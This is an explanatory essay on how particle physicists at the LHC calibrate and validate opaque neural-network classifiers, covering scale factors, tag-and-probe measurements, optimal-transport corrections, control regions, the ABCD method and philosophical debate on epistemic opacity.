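# How particle physicists validate classifiers they cannot interpret, and what carries over to AI systems

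## What a classifier does in a collider experiment

A particle collider drives beams of particles into each other inside a detector, and physicists study what comes out. The largest, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at the CERN laboratory in Geneva, collides protons. Most of these collisions produce particles that physicists have known for decades. The rare ones that might contain something new can look almost the same, so experimenters use classifiers to separate them. A classifier is a program, increasingly often a deep neural network, that turns the record of a collision into a number, which is higher the more promising the collision looks.

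Nobody can tell from a network's thousands or millions of internal settings why it rates one collision above another. Physicists still base discoveries and measurements on these ratings. They can do this because they measure how often the network errs and design the analysis so that most of its errors cannot produce a wrong answer. Anyone who has to vouch for an AI system without understanding its workings faces a similar problem.

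### From collision to score

Physicists call the detector's record of one collision an event. At the LHC, the beams cross 40 million times a second and an event takes up about 1.6 megabytes, according to the lecture notes *Modern Machine Learning for LHC Physicists* (Plehn, Butter and colleagues, 2024). No experiment could store all of that data, so a fast filter called the trigger immediately selects what to keep. It discards more than 99.99 percent (Karagiorgi, Kasieczka and colleagues, 2021, *Machine Learning in the Search for New Fundamental Physics*).

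Much of what remains comes in jets. Protons consist of quarks and gluons, and a quark or gluon knocked loose in a collision cannot travel far by itself. It turns into a jet, a narrow spray of other particles that the detector registers. A heavy particle such as a top quark or a Higgs boson can also leave a single jet if it moves fast enough when it decays. A jet holds tens to hundreds of particles, each with its own momentum and charge. Some classifiers use the arrangement of these particles to identify what produced the jet, a task called tagging. Other classifiers use the whole event.

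The process that physicists are looking for in an analysis is called the signal, and the known processes that resemble it are called the background. Which processes count as signal depends on the analysis. Top quarks, for example, are the signal in a measurement of top quarks but part of the background in a search for a heavier particle that decays in a similar way.

A classifier gives each event or jet a score, and physicists choose a threshold and keep those that score above it. The efficiency is the share of true signal that passes, and the mistag rate is the share of background that passes. Physicists call a fixed threshold a working point and usually label it by its efficiency. For example, ATLAS, one of the LHC's two big general-purpose experiments, uses a neural network called DL1 to find jets from bottom quarks. Karagiorgi and colleagues report that at its 70 percent working point,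 DL1 lets through one in 390 jets from light quarks. A higher threshold would let through fewer light-quark jets but also lose more bottom-quark jets.

Training fixes the network's internal settings. Its makers feed it examples with the right answer attached, 1 for signal and 0 for background, and adjust the settings step by step to reduce a penalty that grows when the network scores an example confidently on the wrong side. The ATLAS Collaboration (2025), in *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS*, writes down what a perfect outcome would be. If signal and background carry equal total weight in the training sample, the ideal score for an event with measured properties x is

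s(x) = p(x|S) / [p(x|S) + p(x|B)],

where p(x|S) and p(x|B) are the probability densities of those properties in signal events and in background events. A pattern four times as common in signal as in background should therefore score 4/5, or 0.8. Ranking events by this score amounts to ranking them by the ratio p(x|S)/p(x|B), and a theorem of statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, guarantees that no other ranking keeps more signal for the same amount of background. Real networks only come near this. Training samples are finite and training can settle on a mediocre solution, and wherever the ranking departs from the ideal one, the selection loses signal or admits more background than it had to.

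### Why the training data are simulated

The right answers have to come from a source other than real collisions. When the detector registers two jets and an electron, the record does not show which process produced them. This is partly a difficulty of principle, because collisions are quantum events. Distinct processes inside one collision can interfere with each other, as Boge and de Regt explain in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics*, so there may be no fact about which process took place in a single event.

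So physicists simulate collisions with a chain of programs. The programs start from the equations of a theory, generate random collisions with the probabilities those equations give, follow the quarks and gluons as they turn into jets, and then imitate the detector's response to every particle. They record what happened in each simulated event, so its label is known. The theory need not be true. Plehn and colleagues point out that physicists can simulate any world whose equations they can write down, which is how they train a classifier to recognize a particle that nobody has ever seen. The physicist Matthew Schwartz, whom King (2025) quotes in *Deep Learning and Model Independence*, recalls that colleagues used to work out from first principles why the spray from one particle should differ from the spray from another. Now they "simply simulate the events" and leave the network to find the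 difference.

Most searches still take both their signal and their background examples from simulation, but some train on real events. In a method called Classification Without Labels, physicists take two samples of real events, one of which should contain a larger share of signal, and train a network to tell the samples apart. If signal events look alike in both samples, and background events do too, the samples differ only in their share of signal, and the network learns to rank events much as one trained on labeled events would. ATLAS carried out the first such search, using events with two jets and a network with only two input features.

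A collider classifier is therefore trained on one kind of data and used on another, a difference that machine-learning researchers call a distribution shift. Elsewhere the shift may develop after deployment, but here it is present from the start. The simulations are elaborate but only approximate reality, as both Nachman and Shimmin (2019), in *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, and Karagiorgi and colleagues stress. Theorists only partly understand how quarks turn into the particles that reach the detector, and no model of a detector matches the real one exactly. A test on fresh simulated events, the equivalent of the usual held-out test set, measures how the classifier performs in simulation but not how far the simulation differs from reality. Physicists have to measure the efficiency and the mistag rate again on real collisions. They then correct the simulation by the scale factor, which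 is the ratio of the measured rate to the simulated one.

### What a bad classifier costs

Karagiorgi and colleagues divide a search into two tasks. The first, which the classifier performs, is to select events among which new physics, if it exists, would be over-represented. The second is to predict how many background events pass the same selection. Physicists then compare this prediction with the number of events they count, and the comparison is sound only if the prediction is reliable.

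The ATLAS Collaboration draws the consequence for analyses that sort events into a histogram, by classifier score for example. Imperfect training gives a less than optimal quantity to plot, and the analysis becomes slightly less sensitive. It does not bias the measured value, and it does not make the stated uncertainty intervals wrong. The reason is that each bin of the histogram is only a box with events in it. The number of events in a box follows the Poisson distribution, the standard law for counts of independent random occurrences, and the formula for that law is exact however clever or stupid the rule that assigned events to boxes. (The protection disappears, the collaboration adds, when physicists skip the counting and use the network's output itself as the estimate of a probability.)

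However, the formula needs the correct expected number of events in each box. An example with round figures shows how much the result depends on that number.

Suppose a data sample contains 100 signal events and 1,000,000 background events. A background count fluctuates at random by about the square root of its expected value, here 1,000, so an extra 100 events would go unnoticed. Physicists express an excess in standard deviations, or sigma, by dividing the signal count by the square root of the background count (S/√B), which here gives 0.1 sigma. By convention they claim a discovery at 5 sigma, which background fluctuations alone would reach about once in 3.5 million tries.

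A good classifier keeps 50 of the signal events and 100 of the background events, so S/√B is now 50/10, or 5. Nachman and Shimmin give the general rule that a threshold multiplies the significance by the efficiency divided by the square root of the mistag rate. Here that is 0.5/0.01, a fiftyfold gain. The S/√B formula assumes that S is much smaller than B, which is hardly true here. An exact Poisson calculation gives about 4.6, but the formula is good enough for comparing classifiers.

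A worse classifier keeps the same 50 signal events but 400 background events, so S/√B falls to 50/20, or 2.5. The physicists miss their discovery, or wait until they have four times as much data. But if they know to expect 400 background events, the 2.5 sigma they report is correct.

Even the good classifier can lead to a false discovery when there is no signal, if the physicists have its mistag rate wrong. Suppose they expect 100 background events to pass, but the true expectation is 150. They count about 150, subtract 100, divide by √100 and announce a 5-sigma discovery of a particle that does not exist. They relied on a mistag rate of 0.010 percent, and the real one is 0.015 percent. In terms of accuracy on background events, that is 99.990 percent against 99.985 percent, a difference that would be lost to rounding in most machine-learning evaluations. More data would not help, because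 with ten times as many events the false signal would grow to nearly 16 sigma.

If physicists overestimate the classifier's efficiency, they underestimate the signal. Suppose they think it keeps half the signal when it keeps only a quarter. An excess of 25 events would then lead them to infer 50 signal events when there were 100. If they see no excess, they may rule out a particle that exists. The efficiency is also harder to check than the rate at which background passes, because there is no real sample of a particle nobody has observed. Karagiorgi and colleagues note that physicists can calibrate such taggers on real data only for the background.

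Poor training is therefore fairly harmless, but good training may do harm if the simulation is flawed. A network learns to use the features that best separate the simulated samples. If the simulation gets one of those features wrong, the events that pass the threshold could be the ones the simulation describes worst. In that case, only a measurement in real data will give the right expected count.

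### The dispute over opacity

Philosophers of science, following Paul Humphreys, call a process epistemically opaque when the people who rely on it cannot know everything that bears on whether its results should be believed. Deep networks fit this description because anyone with access to their weights can read them and still not know how the network reaches its results. Philosophers disagree about whether this opacity undermines the results, and much of the disagreement is about what outside checks can establish.

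Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that opacity does no harm as long as scientists use a network to find an idea and then justify the idea by other means. In one of Duede's cases, from the mathematics of knots, a network predicted one property of a knot from several others with 78 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent by chance. This persuaded mathematicians that a connection existed, and they worked out what it was and proved it. The proof does not depend on the network. Duede thinks opacity does matter when the network's output is itself the finding, and concedes that nobody has yet shown such outputs to be reliable on anything beyond inductive grounds, such as accuracy on held-out data.

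A collider classifier falls somewhere between these. Physicists cannot discard its selection afterwards the way the mathematicians discarded their network, because the published count consists of the events it selected. But they do not ask anyone to believe an individual score. The finding is a gap between a count and a prediction, and rates measured on real collisions support it. This is still inductive evidence, which Duede says falls short of what most disciplines demand, but unlike accuracy on simulated events, it comes from the population that the claim is about.

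Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, takes a stricter view, arguing that statistics alone cannot show that a deep network is reliable and that interpretability has to come first. Any error estimate rests on assumptions that data alone cannot establish, because infinitely many models fit the same data but predict different results for the next case. Scientists can at least examine these assumptions in a simple model, but a deep network is too complex for that. Scorzato makes an exception where someone can verify the network's suggestions independently, since the evidence then comes from the check and the network only saves time. The exception does not cover uses where it matters how much the network missed, which is a problem for physics because the conclusion of a search that finds nothing depends on that number. If physicists estimate the efficiency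 for an unseen particle from simulation, their conclusion also depends on the simulation's accuracy.

Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, are more hopeful about the use of opaque methods in astronomy. They argue that scientists can establish that such a method is reliable without understanding how it works, provided that other methods check its results independently, and that where such checks exist there is little need to push for interpretable networks. They also find that astronomers do not fully understand their own simulations of the hot plasma around the black hole at the center of our galaxy, which makes a network trained on those simulations harder to trust. Collider physicists understand their simulations far better, but their classifiers depend on simulations in the same way.

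Accuracy alone still does not make a classifier reliable. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) argues that belief in an output is justified if a reliable system produced it, and looks for signs of reliability outside the algorithm, in formal testing, expert competence and research practice. Durán's cautionary example is a network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It was about 95 percent accurate, and its accuracy fell to chance when they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, as a sound method's should, but Durán still considers it unreliable.

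Boge, in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, distinguishes how a network works from what it has learned, and argues that only not knowing what it has learned is a new problem. Even the makers of measuring instruments don't fully know how their devices behave in detail, and high-energy physicists constantly reassess the resulting uncertainties. Boge and de Regt describe an experiment in which Chang and colleagues trained a network to pick out simulated events containing a hypothetical particle. The researchers then reweighted the events so that the distribution of one quantity, the invariant mass, became flat, and the network could no longer distinguish signal from background. They had never given the network the mass as an input, but it had reconstructed the mass from more basic measurements.

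Boge and de Regt worry about this mainly because a network might use a quantity for which physicists have no concept, leaving them with a discovery they cannot explain. The count would still be valid if the background prediction were right. But many searches predict the background at one mass from the events at neighboring masses, and a network that infers the mass from its inputs can make that prediction wrong.

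## Measuring a classifier's error rates in real collisions

Real jets come without labels, so to measure a classifier's efficiency on them, physicists need a sample of jets or particles whose identity they can infer without using that classifier. They find such samples in decays where they can identify one particle with confidence and work out from it what the others must be.

### Inferring labels from the rest of the event

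The simplest version of this idea is called tag-and-probe. The LHC produces large numbers of Z bosons, heavy particles that sometimes decay into two electrons (strictly, an electron and its antiparticle). Physicists look for an event with one electron that meets very strict criteria, the tag, and a second particle that meets only loose ones, the probe. From the energies and directions of the two, they calculate the mass of the particle that would have produced both. If that mass is close to the Z boson's mass of 91 GeV, the probe is almost certainly an electron too, whatever score a classifier gives it. (Physicists use the GeV as a unit of energy, mass and momentum, and a proton has a mass of just under 1 GeV.) The share of probes that pass the classifier's threshold is an estimate of its efficiency for electrons.

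The method works only if physicists choose the probes without regard to the features the classifier uses. If they chose only especially clean probes, they would measure the efficiency on easy cases and overestimate it. They also have to allow for pairs of unrelated particles that happen to have the right combined mass. They can estimate roughly how many there are from the number of pairs with masses just above and just below 91 GeV. ATLAS corrects its simulated electrons and muons with measurements on Z decays. CMS, the other big general-purpose experiment at the LHC, uses Z bosons that decay into tau leptons to check DeepTau, its neural network for identifying taus.

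The best source of jets from bottom quarks, or b-jets, is the top quark. It nearly always decays into a bottom quark and a W boson, and the W boson may then decay into an electron or a muon, plus a neutrino that escapes undetected. Collisions usually produce top quarks in pairs. If one top quark produces an electron and the other a muon, the detector should record an electron, a muon of opposite charge and two jets, both b-jets.

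*ATLAS b-jet identification performance and efficiency measurement with tt̄ events* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2019) uses events of this kind from the 2015 to 2017 data. Requiring one electron and one muon removes most events with a Z boson, because Z bosons decay into pairs of the same kind, such as two electrons or two muons. Requiring exactly two jets removes many events with extra jets. According to the simulation, 85 percent of the remaining events are top-quark pairs decaying in the intended way, but only about 65 percent of those have two b-jets. In most of the others, a jet radiated by one of the colliding or outgoing particles has taken the place of a b-jet.

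To improve the purity, the collaboration also paired each jet with the electron or the muon and calculated the mass of each pair. If a jet and its partner come from the same top quark, their combined mass should be below about 175 GeV, because the top quark's mass is 172.5 GeV and the neutrino carries away some of the energy. The collaboration kept events in which both pairs met this condition. In most ranges of jet momentum, more than 70 percent of these events have two b-jets. The share falls to 19 percent when both jets have very little momentum and rises to 93 percent when both have a lot. The classifier does not use electrons or muons outside the jet, so this selection does not favor jets that are easy to tag.

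### From a count to a scale factor

Suppose physicists have collected 10,000 probe jets, of which 10 percent are not b-jets, and they know from other measurements that 1 percent of such jets pass the threshold. They find that 5,995 probes pass. About 10 of these are intruders (1 percent of 1,000), which leaves 5,985 out of 9,000 b-jets, an efficiency of 66.5 percent. As a formula,

ε_b = [f_pass − (1 − f_b) × ε_other] / f_b,

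where f_pass is the share of all probes that pass, f_b is the share that are b-jets, and ε_other is the rate at which the other jets pass. If the efficiency in simulation is 70 percent, the scale factor is 66.5/70, or 0.95.

The measured efficiency depends far more on the purity of the sample than on the mistag rate. If the other jets passed 2 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, the efficiency would be 66.4 percent, almost unchanged. But if 12 percent of the probes were not b-jets instead of 10 percent, the efficiency would be 68.0 percent and the scale factor 0.97. That shift in efficiency is about three times the random error from having only 10,000 probes.

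Purity was the weak point of ATLAS's earlier measurement, which relied on simulation for the mix of jets. In 2019 the collaboration used the data to help determine the mix. It kept the events in which one or both of the pairs had too high a mass and sorted them into three control regions, parts of the data that contain more of the unwanted jets. A single fit then adjusted the mix of jets and the tagging probabilities together to match the counts in 1,260 categories of events. This reduced the total uncertainty by up to a factor of two.

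Taggers perform differently on jets of different momentum, so the collaboration measured the efficiency separately in nine ranges of transverse momentum, the part of a jet's momentum at right angles to the beam. At the 70 percent working point of MV2, one of the two taggers it tested, the uncertainty in the efficiency was between 1 and 1.5 percent for jets from 40 to 250 GeV. It was nearly 8 percent for jets with the lowest transverse momentum and about 3 percent above 250 GeV, where there were fewer jets.

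These numbers still depend partly on simulation, which predicts how each combination of jets divides among the regions. The collaboration therefore repeated the whole analysis with a different program for simulating how quarks turn into jets, and counted the change in the result as an uncertainty. It also ran a closure test, which checks that a method recovers a known answer. The fit recovered the right efficiencies, to within the expected errors, from artificial data with a known mix of jets. Separate measurements on the 2015–2016 data and the 2017 data agreed, as did measurements on more and less crowded beam crossings.

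### Correcting the jets that fail

Physicists apply a scale factor as a weight. With the numbers above, each simulated b-jet that passes the threshold counts as 0.95 of a jet. A simulated event with two such jets counts as 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025, of an event.

The jets that fail need a correction as well. If fewer b-jets pass in reality than in simulation, more must fail, so each failing b-jet gets a weight above 1:

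(1 − 0.665) / (1 − 0.70) = 1.117.

Without this second weight, the correction would reduce the total number of jets in the sample. In 1,000 simulated events with two b-jets each, a tagger with an efficiency of 70 percent finds both jets in 490 events, one in 420 and neither in 90. After weighting, the numbers are 442, 446 and 112, which still add up to 1,000.

The last of these numbers matters to any analysis that removes top quarks by rejecting events with a tagged jet. The background estimate would be 90 of these events, when 112 actually remain. A 5 percent error in the efficiency thus causes an error of about 25 percent in the background. For the same reason, physicists carry the uncertainty in a scale factor into the final fit instead of treating the factor as exact.

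*A continuous calibration of the ATLAS flavour-tagging classifiers via optimal transportation maps* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) reports scale factors for b-jets that typically differ from 1 by less than 5 percent. The corrections can reach 20 percent for c-jets, which come from charm quarks, and 50 percent for light jets, which come from lighter quarks or gluons. Light jets can look like b-jets when a particle decays in flight, a photon turns into an electron pair in the detector material, or the detector measures a track badly. The paper describes these effects as hard to simulate, and radiation damage to the detector changes some of them over time.

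So the simulation is most accurate for the jets the tagger should accept and least accurate for those it should reject. The false discovery in the earlier example came from a mistag rate 50% higher than the physicists expected, and an uncorrected light-jet rate can be wrong by that much.

### Calibrating a transformer

*Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (Aad, Aakvaag and colleagues, 2026) presents GN2, the network ATLAS currently uses as its tagger. GN2 replaces DL1d, a later version of DL1. Both look for traces of b-hadrons, the particles that bottom quarks form. A b-hadron lives for about 1.5 trillionths of a second, long enough to travel between a few millimeters and a few centimeters, so its decay products leave tracks that start some distance from the collision point.

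For DL1d, physicists wrote separate algorithms to search for displaced tracks and their common starting points, and the network combined 44 quantities, most of them from these algorithms. GN2 works from the tracks directly, up to 40 per jet. It is a transformer, the kind of network on which large language models are based. In each of its four layers, a mechanism called attention updates the network's description of every track with information from the other tracks. The network then merges these descriptions into one description of the jet and produces four probabilities: p_b for a b-jet, p_c for a c-jet, p_τ for a jet from a tau lepton and p_u for a light jet. Physicists combine them into the score

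D_b = log[p_b / (0.2 p_c + 0.05 p_τ + 0.75 p_u)],

which compares the b-jet probability with a weighted mix of the alternatives. GN2 has about 2.3 million adjustable parameters, and its training used some 260 million simulated jets.

During training, GN2 also had to predict what kind of process produced each track and whether each pair of tracks started at the same point. Leaving out both tasks lowers its rejection, the inverse of the mistag rate, by up to 30 percent. Its predictions on these tasks also give physicists a partial view of what the network has found in a jet. In simulation, GN2 correctly identifies 84 percent of the tracks that come from the decay of a b-hadron.

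To calibrate the classifier, Aad and colleagues measure how often each type of jet passes at fixed working points, because they consider it impractical to correct every input variable that the simulation gets slightly wrong. For b-jets they use events with an electron, a muon and two jets, as in the 2019 measurement. For c-jets they use top-quark pairs in which one W boson decays into two quarks, since one of these is often a charm quark. These events contain four jets, and a fit to their energies and directions identifies the two that most likely came from that W boson.

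The mistag rate for light jets is the one for which simulation is least reliable, and it is also the hardest to measure because the tagger rejects light jets so well. In a sample of jets produced alongside Z bosons, so few light jets pass the tagger that genuine b-jets and c-jets outnumber them. Physicists therefore measure this rate less directly than the others. They transform some of the track variables to make a modified tagger that finds fewer b-jets and c-jets but lets through light jets at almost the same rate. They then measure the modified tagger's mistag rate and extrapolate from it to the real tagger's. This extrapolation is one of the largest sources of uncertainty in the result.

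At the 70 percent working point, GN2's rejection in real data is 3.5 times DL1d's for c-jets and 1.8 times for light jets. For every 1,000 c-jets that DL1d would let through, GN2 lets through about 290. For light jets, the figure is about 560. In simulation, the improvement factors were a little over 3 and 1.6, so the improvement carried over to real collisions.

In 2019 ATLAS used the same kind of top-quark events to calibrate both DL1, a neural network, and MV2, which is built from decision trees. When ATLAS moved to a transformer, it needed new measurements but no new theory of how the tagger reaches its scores. This kind of calibration is the outside check that the more hopeful philosophers had in mind, and for b-jets it is accurate to about 1 percent over much of the momentum range.

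### Correcting the scores themselves

A scale factor for the 70 percent working point corrects only the share of jets above that threshold, not the distribution of scores on either side of it. ATLAS calibrates five working points for GN2. An analysis that needs a different working point, or a score that weights c-jets against light jets differently, needs new measurements. This restricts searches in which the best threshold varies from event to event, or which need unusually strong rejection of c-jets.

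The continuous calibration of 2025 removes this restriction for b-jets. It uses DL1r, a close relative of DL1d, and changes the scores of simulated jets so that their whole distribution matches the data. If each jet had only one score, this would simply mean matching percentiles, so a simulated jet at the 30th percentile of simulated scores would receive the score at the 30th percentile of real ones.

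DL1r has three outputs, however, and there are endlessly many ways to rearrange points in three dimensions so that they end up with the right distribution. ATLAS chooses the one that moves them least. If q stands for a jet's three outputs (each converted from a probability p to log[p/(1−p)]) and T(q) for their corrected values, the calibration minimizes

∫ |T(q) − q|² p_sim(q) dq,

the average squared distance that the simulated scores move, on the condition that they end up distributed as in the data. The theory of such problems, called optimal transport, dates back to the eighteenth century. The collaboration's reason for preferring the smallest change is that the simulation contains decades of tested knowledge about how particles behave, and a correction should disturb as little of it as possible.

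For squared distances, a theorem guarantees that the best map is unique and is the gradient of a convex function, one that curves upward everywhere. ATLAS trains neural networks whose structure forces them to be convex and uses the gradient of one of them as the map. The map depends on the jet's transverse momentum. One neural network thus corrects another's output, but physicists can still check the result by counting how many jets pass.

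At momenta between 30 and 100 GeV, the map shifts each of the three outputs by at most 0.1 on average. The shifts grow to between 0.5 and 0.75 at the lowest and highest momenta. The b-jet output goes down on average at every momentum, so real b-jets look slightly less like b-jets than simulated ones do. With the correction, the simulation agreed with the data at all four standard working points and for the selections from an ATLAS search for Higgs bosons decaying into charm quarks, which use the outputs differently. Because the method shifts each jet's outputs instead of weighting the jet, the number of jets stays the same without a separate correction for jets that fail the selection.

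The method's biggest disadvantage is that, unlike the 2019 fit, it cannot yet use control regions to determine the mix of jets. It takes the share of b-jets from simulation, so errors in the simulation of top-quark events affect it more. Its overall precision is still similar to the older method's, because requiring the correction to vary smoothly reduces the random error.

A second drawback is that when physicists vary the map to see how its uncertainty affects their result, some jets cross a threshold, which adds random fluctuations that a change of weights would not cause. Weighting a jet also changes the distribution of every quantity correlated with its score, whereas changing the score itself does not change those quantities. The collaboration does not consider either behavior better in general, since which is better depends on the purpose of the analysis.

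### Whether a calibration holds in another population

Both methods measure the tagger's performance on jets from top-quark pairs, but physicists use the results in all kinds of analyses. A scale factor compares the data with a particular simulation, and simulation programs differ in how they model a bottom quark turning into a jet. An analysis that uses a different program from the calibration therefore needs an additional factor. The ATLAS Collaboration (2019) found that these additional factors change the b-jet efficiency by 1 to 3 percent.

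A more serious problem is that a scale factor is an average. ATLAS measures it separately for each type of jet and each range of transverse momentum, but averages over everything else, such as how close a jet is to its neighbors. If the right factor were 1.00 for isolated jets and 0.80 for crowded ones, and three quarters of the calibration jets were isolated, physicists would measure 0.95. In an analysis where only half the jets were isolated, the correct average would be 0.90 (assuming the simulated efficiency is the same for both kinds). The error of 5 percentage points would be several times the stated uncertainty, and nothing in the calibration sample would reveal it.

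*Bias and Priors in Machine Learning Calibrations for High Energy Physics* (Gambhir, Nachman and Thaler, 2022) analyzes this problem in general. It calls a calibration universal if physicists can derive it on one sample and use it on another. Many calibrations are not universal because they depend on the prior, meaning how common each true value was in the sample used to derive them.

Their simplest example is a network that estimates a true quantity, such as an energy, from an imperfect measurement. Standard training makes it output the average true value among the training examples with that measurement. Suppose the true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the detector adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2. Large measurements are mostly due to detector error, so the best-trained network divides every measurement by five. Objects whose true value is 1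 get an average estimate of 0.2. The estimates are right on average over the whole sample but wrong on average for every true value except 0, even when the network is applied to exactly the population it was trained on.

If signal is rarer in use than in training, a classifier's score no longer gives the probability that an event is signal. Physicists mostly avoid this problem by using the score only to select events or jets that pass a threshold. For b-jets, the efficiency is the fraction of true b-jets that pass, so it doesn't change just because b-jets become rarer. It can change if the b-jets themselves differ from those used to measure it.

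Optimal transport also has this problem. Suppose a real detector blurs its measurements more than the simulated one, so the calibration has to stretch the simulated distribution by 10 percent. On a sample centered at 0, the stretch leaves the center in place. Applying the same map to a sample centered at 10 moves the center to 11, even though it was already correct.

Gambhir and colleagues tested a more realistic case with the combined mass of two jets. They used a detailed simulation in place of real data and a faster, cruder one as the simulation to be corrected, so they knew the right answer. They derived a transport map from ordinary jets, and it made the cruder simulation match the detailed one for those jets. When they applied the map to jets from a hypothetical heavy particle with a mass of 2.8 TeV (2,800 GeV), it overcorrected, giving a match that was better than with no correction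 but still poor. They chose an extreme case on purpose, and they expect only a small bias when two populations are similar. But they knew of no calibration based on real data that avoided this problem, and they called on other researchers to find one or prove that none can exist.

The agreement on ordinary jets was no evidence that the map would work elsewhere, because the method guarantees agreement on the sample used to derive the map. ATLAS likewise tested its own transport map on the top-quark events used to derive it. Those tests confirm that the map works as intended on those events, including under many different selections, but they do not test it on jets from another source. ATLAS reduces the risk that the map will fail on such jets by making its corrections specific to the type of jet and its momentum. The collaboration suggests that adding further jet properties may help the calibration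 generalize.

Top-quark pairs yield few b-jets above 400 GeV, so there is hardly any calibration sample for the much more energetic jets that searches for heavy new particles rely on. In the 2019 calibration, ATLAS assumed that the scale factor at 400 GeV stays the same at higher momenta, and added an uncertainty that grows with momentum. To estimate this uncertainty, physicists varied factors they knew could affect the tagger, such as the precision of the tracks and the way b-hadrons interact with the detector material, and recalculated the efficiency in simulation each time. The largest single contribution to this uncertainty at 1,000 GeV was about 4 percent. The procedure covers only the causes of error that the physicists thought to vary, and in 2019 they had not yet done a dedicated study of real samples rich in high-energy b-jets.

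## Predicting background from control regions

Scale factors make a simulated jet pass the tagger as often as a real one, but the simulation may still produce the wrong number of events from some background process or give them the wrong energies. Physicists therefore take as much of the background prediction as they can from real collisions. They count background events outside the region where they are looking for signal, because a count inside it would include any signal, and use the result to estimate the background inside it.

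### From control region to signal region

The signal region is the part of the data in which the sought process would show up, such as all events with a score above 0.9. A control region is a part with little or no signal, usually one in which a single kind of background dominates. Baak, Besjes and colleagues (2014), in *HistFitter software framework for statistical data analysis*, describe how ATLAS gets from one to the other in its searches for supersymmetric particles, hypothetical partners of the known ones. Physicists multiply the number of events they observe in the control region by a transfer factor, which is a ratio of two simulated counts:

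N_SR (predicted) = N_CR (observed) × [N_SR (simulated) / N_CR (simulated)].

Suppose the simulation puts 1,600 events of some background in the control region and 40 in the signal region. The transfer factor is 1/40. If the real control region contains 2,000 events, physicists expect 50 in the signal region instead of the simulated 40.

Because the transfer factor is a ratio, any error that affects both regions in the same proportion cancels. If the simulation produces a fifth too few events everywhere, both of its counts are a fifth too low and the transfer factor is still right. Physicists tend to select control regions somewhat more loosely than the signal region to get more events. With 2,000 events, the random error in the count is about 2 percent, or about one event in the prediction of 50. Real analyses have several backgrounds and no perfectly pure control regions, so a single fit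 adjusts all the backgrounds together.

An error that grows from the control region to the signal region does not cancel. To check for such errors, physicists set aside a validation region, usually between the two. They predict its count in the same way but leave the observed count out of the fit. By convention, they look at the signal region only after prediction and data agree in the validation region.

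Agreement in the validation region is only limited evidence that the prediction for the signal region is right. If the validation region is predicted to contain 200 events, the count fluctuates by about 14, or 7 percent. A simulation that is wrong by 5 percent in the validation region and 15 percent in the signal region would probably pass, and the prediction of 50 events in the signal region would be off by seven or eight. Moving the validation region closer to the signal region makes the test more relevant but also lets more signal into the validation region. Some part of the extrapolation always depends on simulation alone.

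Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, discuss the same kind of correction for neural networks that imitate slow simulation programs. They accept the use of a biased network if physicists correct its output with control data not used in its training and carry the remaining uncertainty into the result. But the correction assumes that the errors vary smoothly, so it may miss a fault confined to a rare part of the data, which is often where signal regions lie.

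### The ABCD method

A widely used alternative measures the transfer factor in real data too. It needs two variables that each help separate signal from background and are statistically independent for background events. A threshold on each variable divides the data into four regions. Region A, the signal region, contains events above both thresholds, B contains those above only the first, C those above only the second, and D those above neither.

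Let N be the total number of background events, p the share above the first threshold and q the share above the second. Independence means that the share above both is p × q, so the expected counts are

A = Npq, B = Np(1 − q), C = N(1 − p)q, D = N(1 − p)(1 − q).

In the product of B and C divided by D, the factors (1 − p) and (1 − q) cancel and Npq remains. Therefore

A = B × C / D.

With 200 events in B, 300 in C and 6,000 in D, the prediction for A is 10. Its relative random error is √(1/200 + 1/300 + 1/6,000), or about 9 percent, so the prediction is 10 ± 0.9. A simpler way to get 10 is to start with the events below the first threshold, where there is one event above the second threshold for every 20 below it (C/D). If the same ratio holds above the first threshold, the 200 events in B imply 10 in A. *Improvement and generalization of ABCD method with Bayesian inference* (2024) notes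 that some physicists therefore call B the control region and C/D the transfer function.

The prediction relies on the two variables being independent. Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues (2020) point out in *ABCDisCo* that a linear correlation of zero is not enough. For example, two variables may tend to take extreme values in the same events, sometimes on the same side and sometimes on opposite sides. Their linear correlation can then be zero even though region A contains more events than the formula predicts.

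Suppose a dependence of this kind raises the true background in A by 30 percent, to 13 events. The formula still gives 10. The three extra events are less than one sigma, so they would not look like a signal. With ten times as much data, however, the formula gives 100 and the true expectation is 130, which produces a false excess of nearly 3 sigma.

*Improved Extrapolation Methods of Data-driven Background Estimation in High-Energy Physics* (2019) adds that the formula is most accurate when the background falls steeply in both variables. Most of the events in A then lie close to its boundaries with the regions physicists use to predict its background.

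### Closure tests

Physicists run closure tests of the formula on background events for which they know the count in A. The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *Machine learning method for enforcing variable independence in background estimation*, measures the failure to close, or nonclosure, as

|1 − (B × C) / (A × D)|.

In the example with 13 true events and a prediction of 10, this is 23 percent. Physicists can multiply the prediction by a correction factor, here 1.3, or keep the prediction and add an uncertainty that covers the gap. An extra uncertainty of 30 percent turns 10 ± 0.9 into 10 ± 3.1. By the simple formula for significance, a 5-sigma discovery would then require about 22 signal events instead of 16. The extra uncertainty matters much more in a large sample. A background of 1,000 events fluctuates by about 32, but an uncertainty of 30 percent is 300 events, and collecting more data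 does not reduce that percentage.

A closure test is easiest to run in simulation, but then it is only as reliable as the simulated relationship between the two variables. The CMS Collaboration had reason to want a test in real data when it searched for top squarks, the supersymmetric partners of top quarks, in events with an electron or muon and at least seven jets. Pairs of ordinary top quarks with extra jets produce very similar events. In an earlier search, CMS had relied on simulation for this background, and the uncertainties were so large that it could not interpret a deviation between the data and the prediction.

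For the new search, CMS trained a network to give each event two scores that were as independent as possible, and used them as the two variables. CMS could not check the formula in A without looking at the possible signal, so it tested the formula inside the control regions. It divided B and D into one smaller set of four regions, C and D into another, and D alone into a third. In each set, it predicted the count in the region nearest to A from the counts in the other three. It then moved the boundaries step by step toward their positions in the full analysis, and stopped when the expected share of signal in the region nearest to A reached 5 percent.

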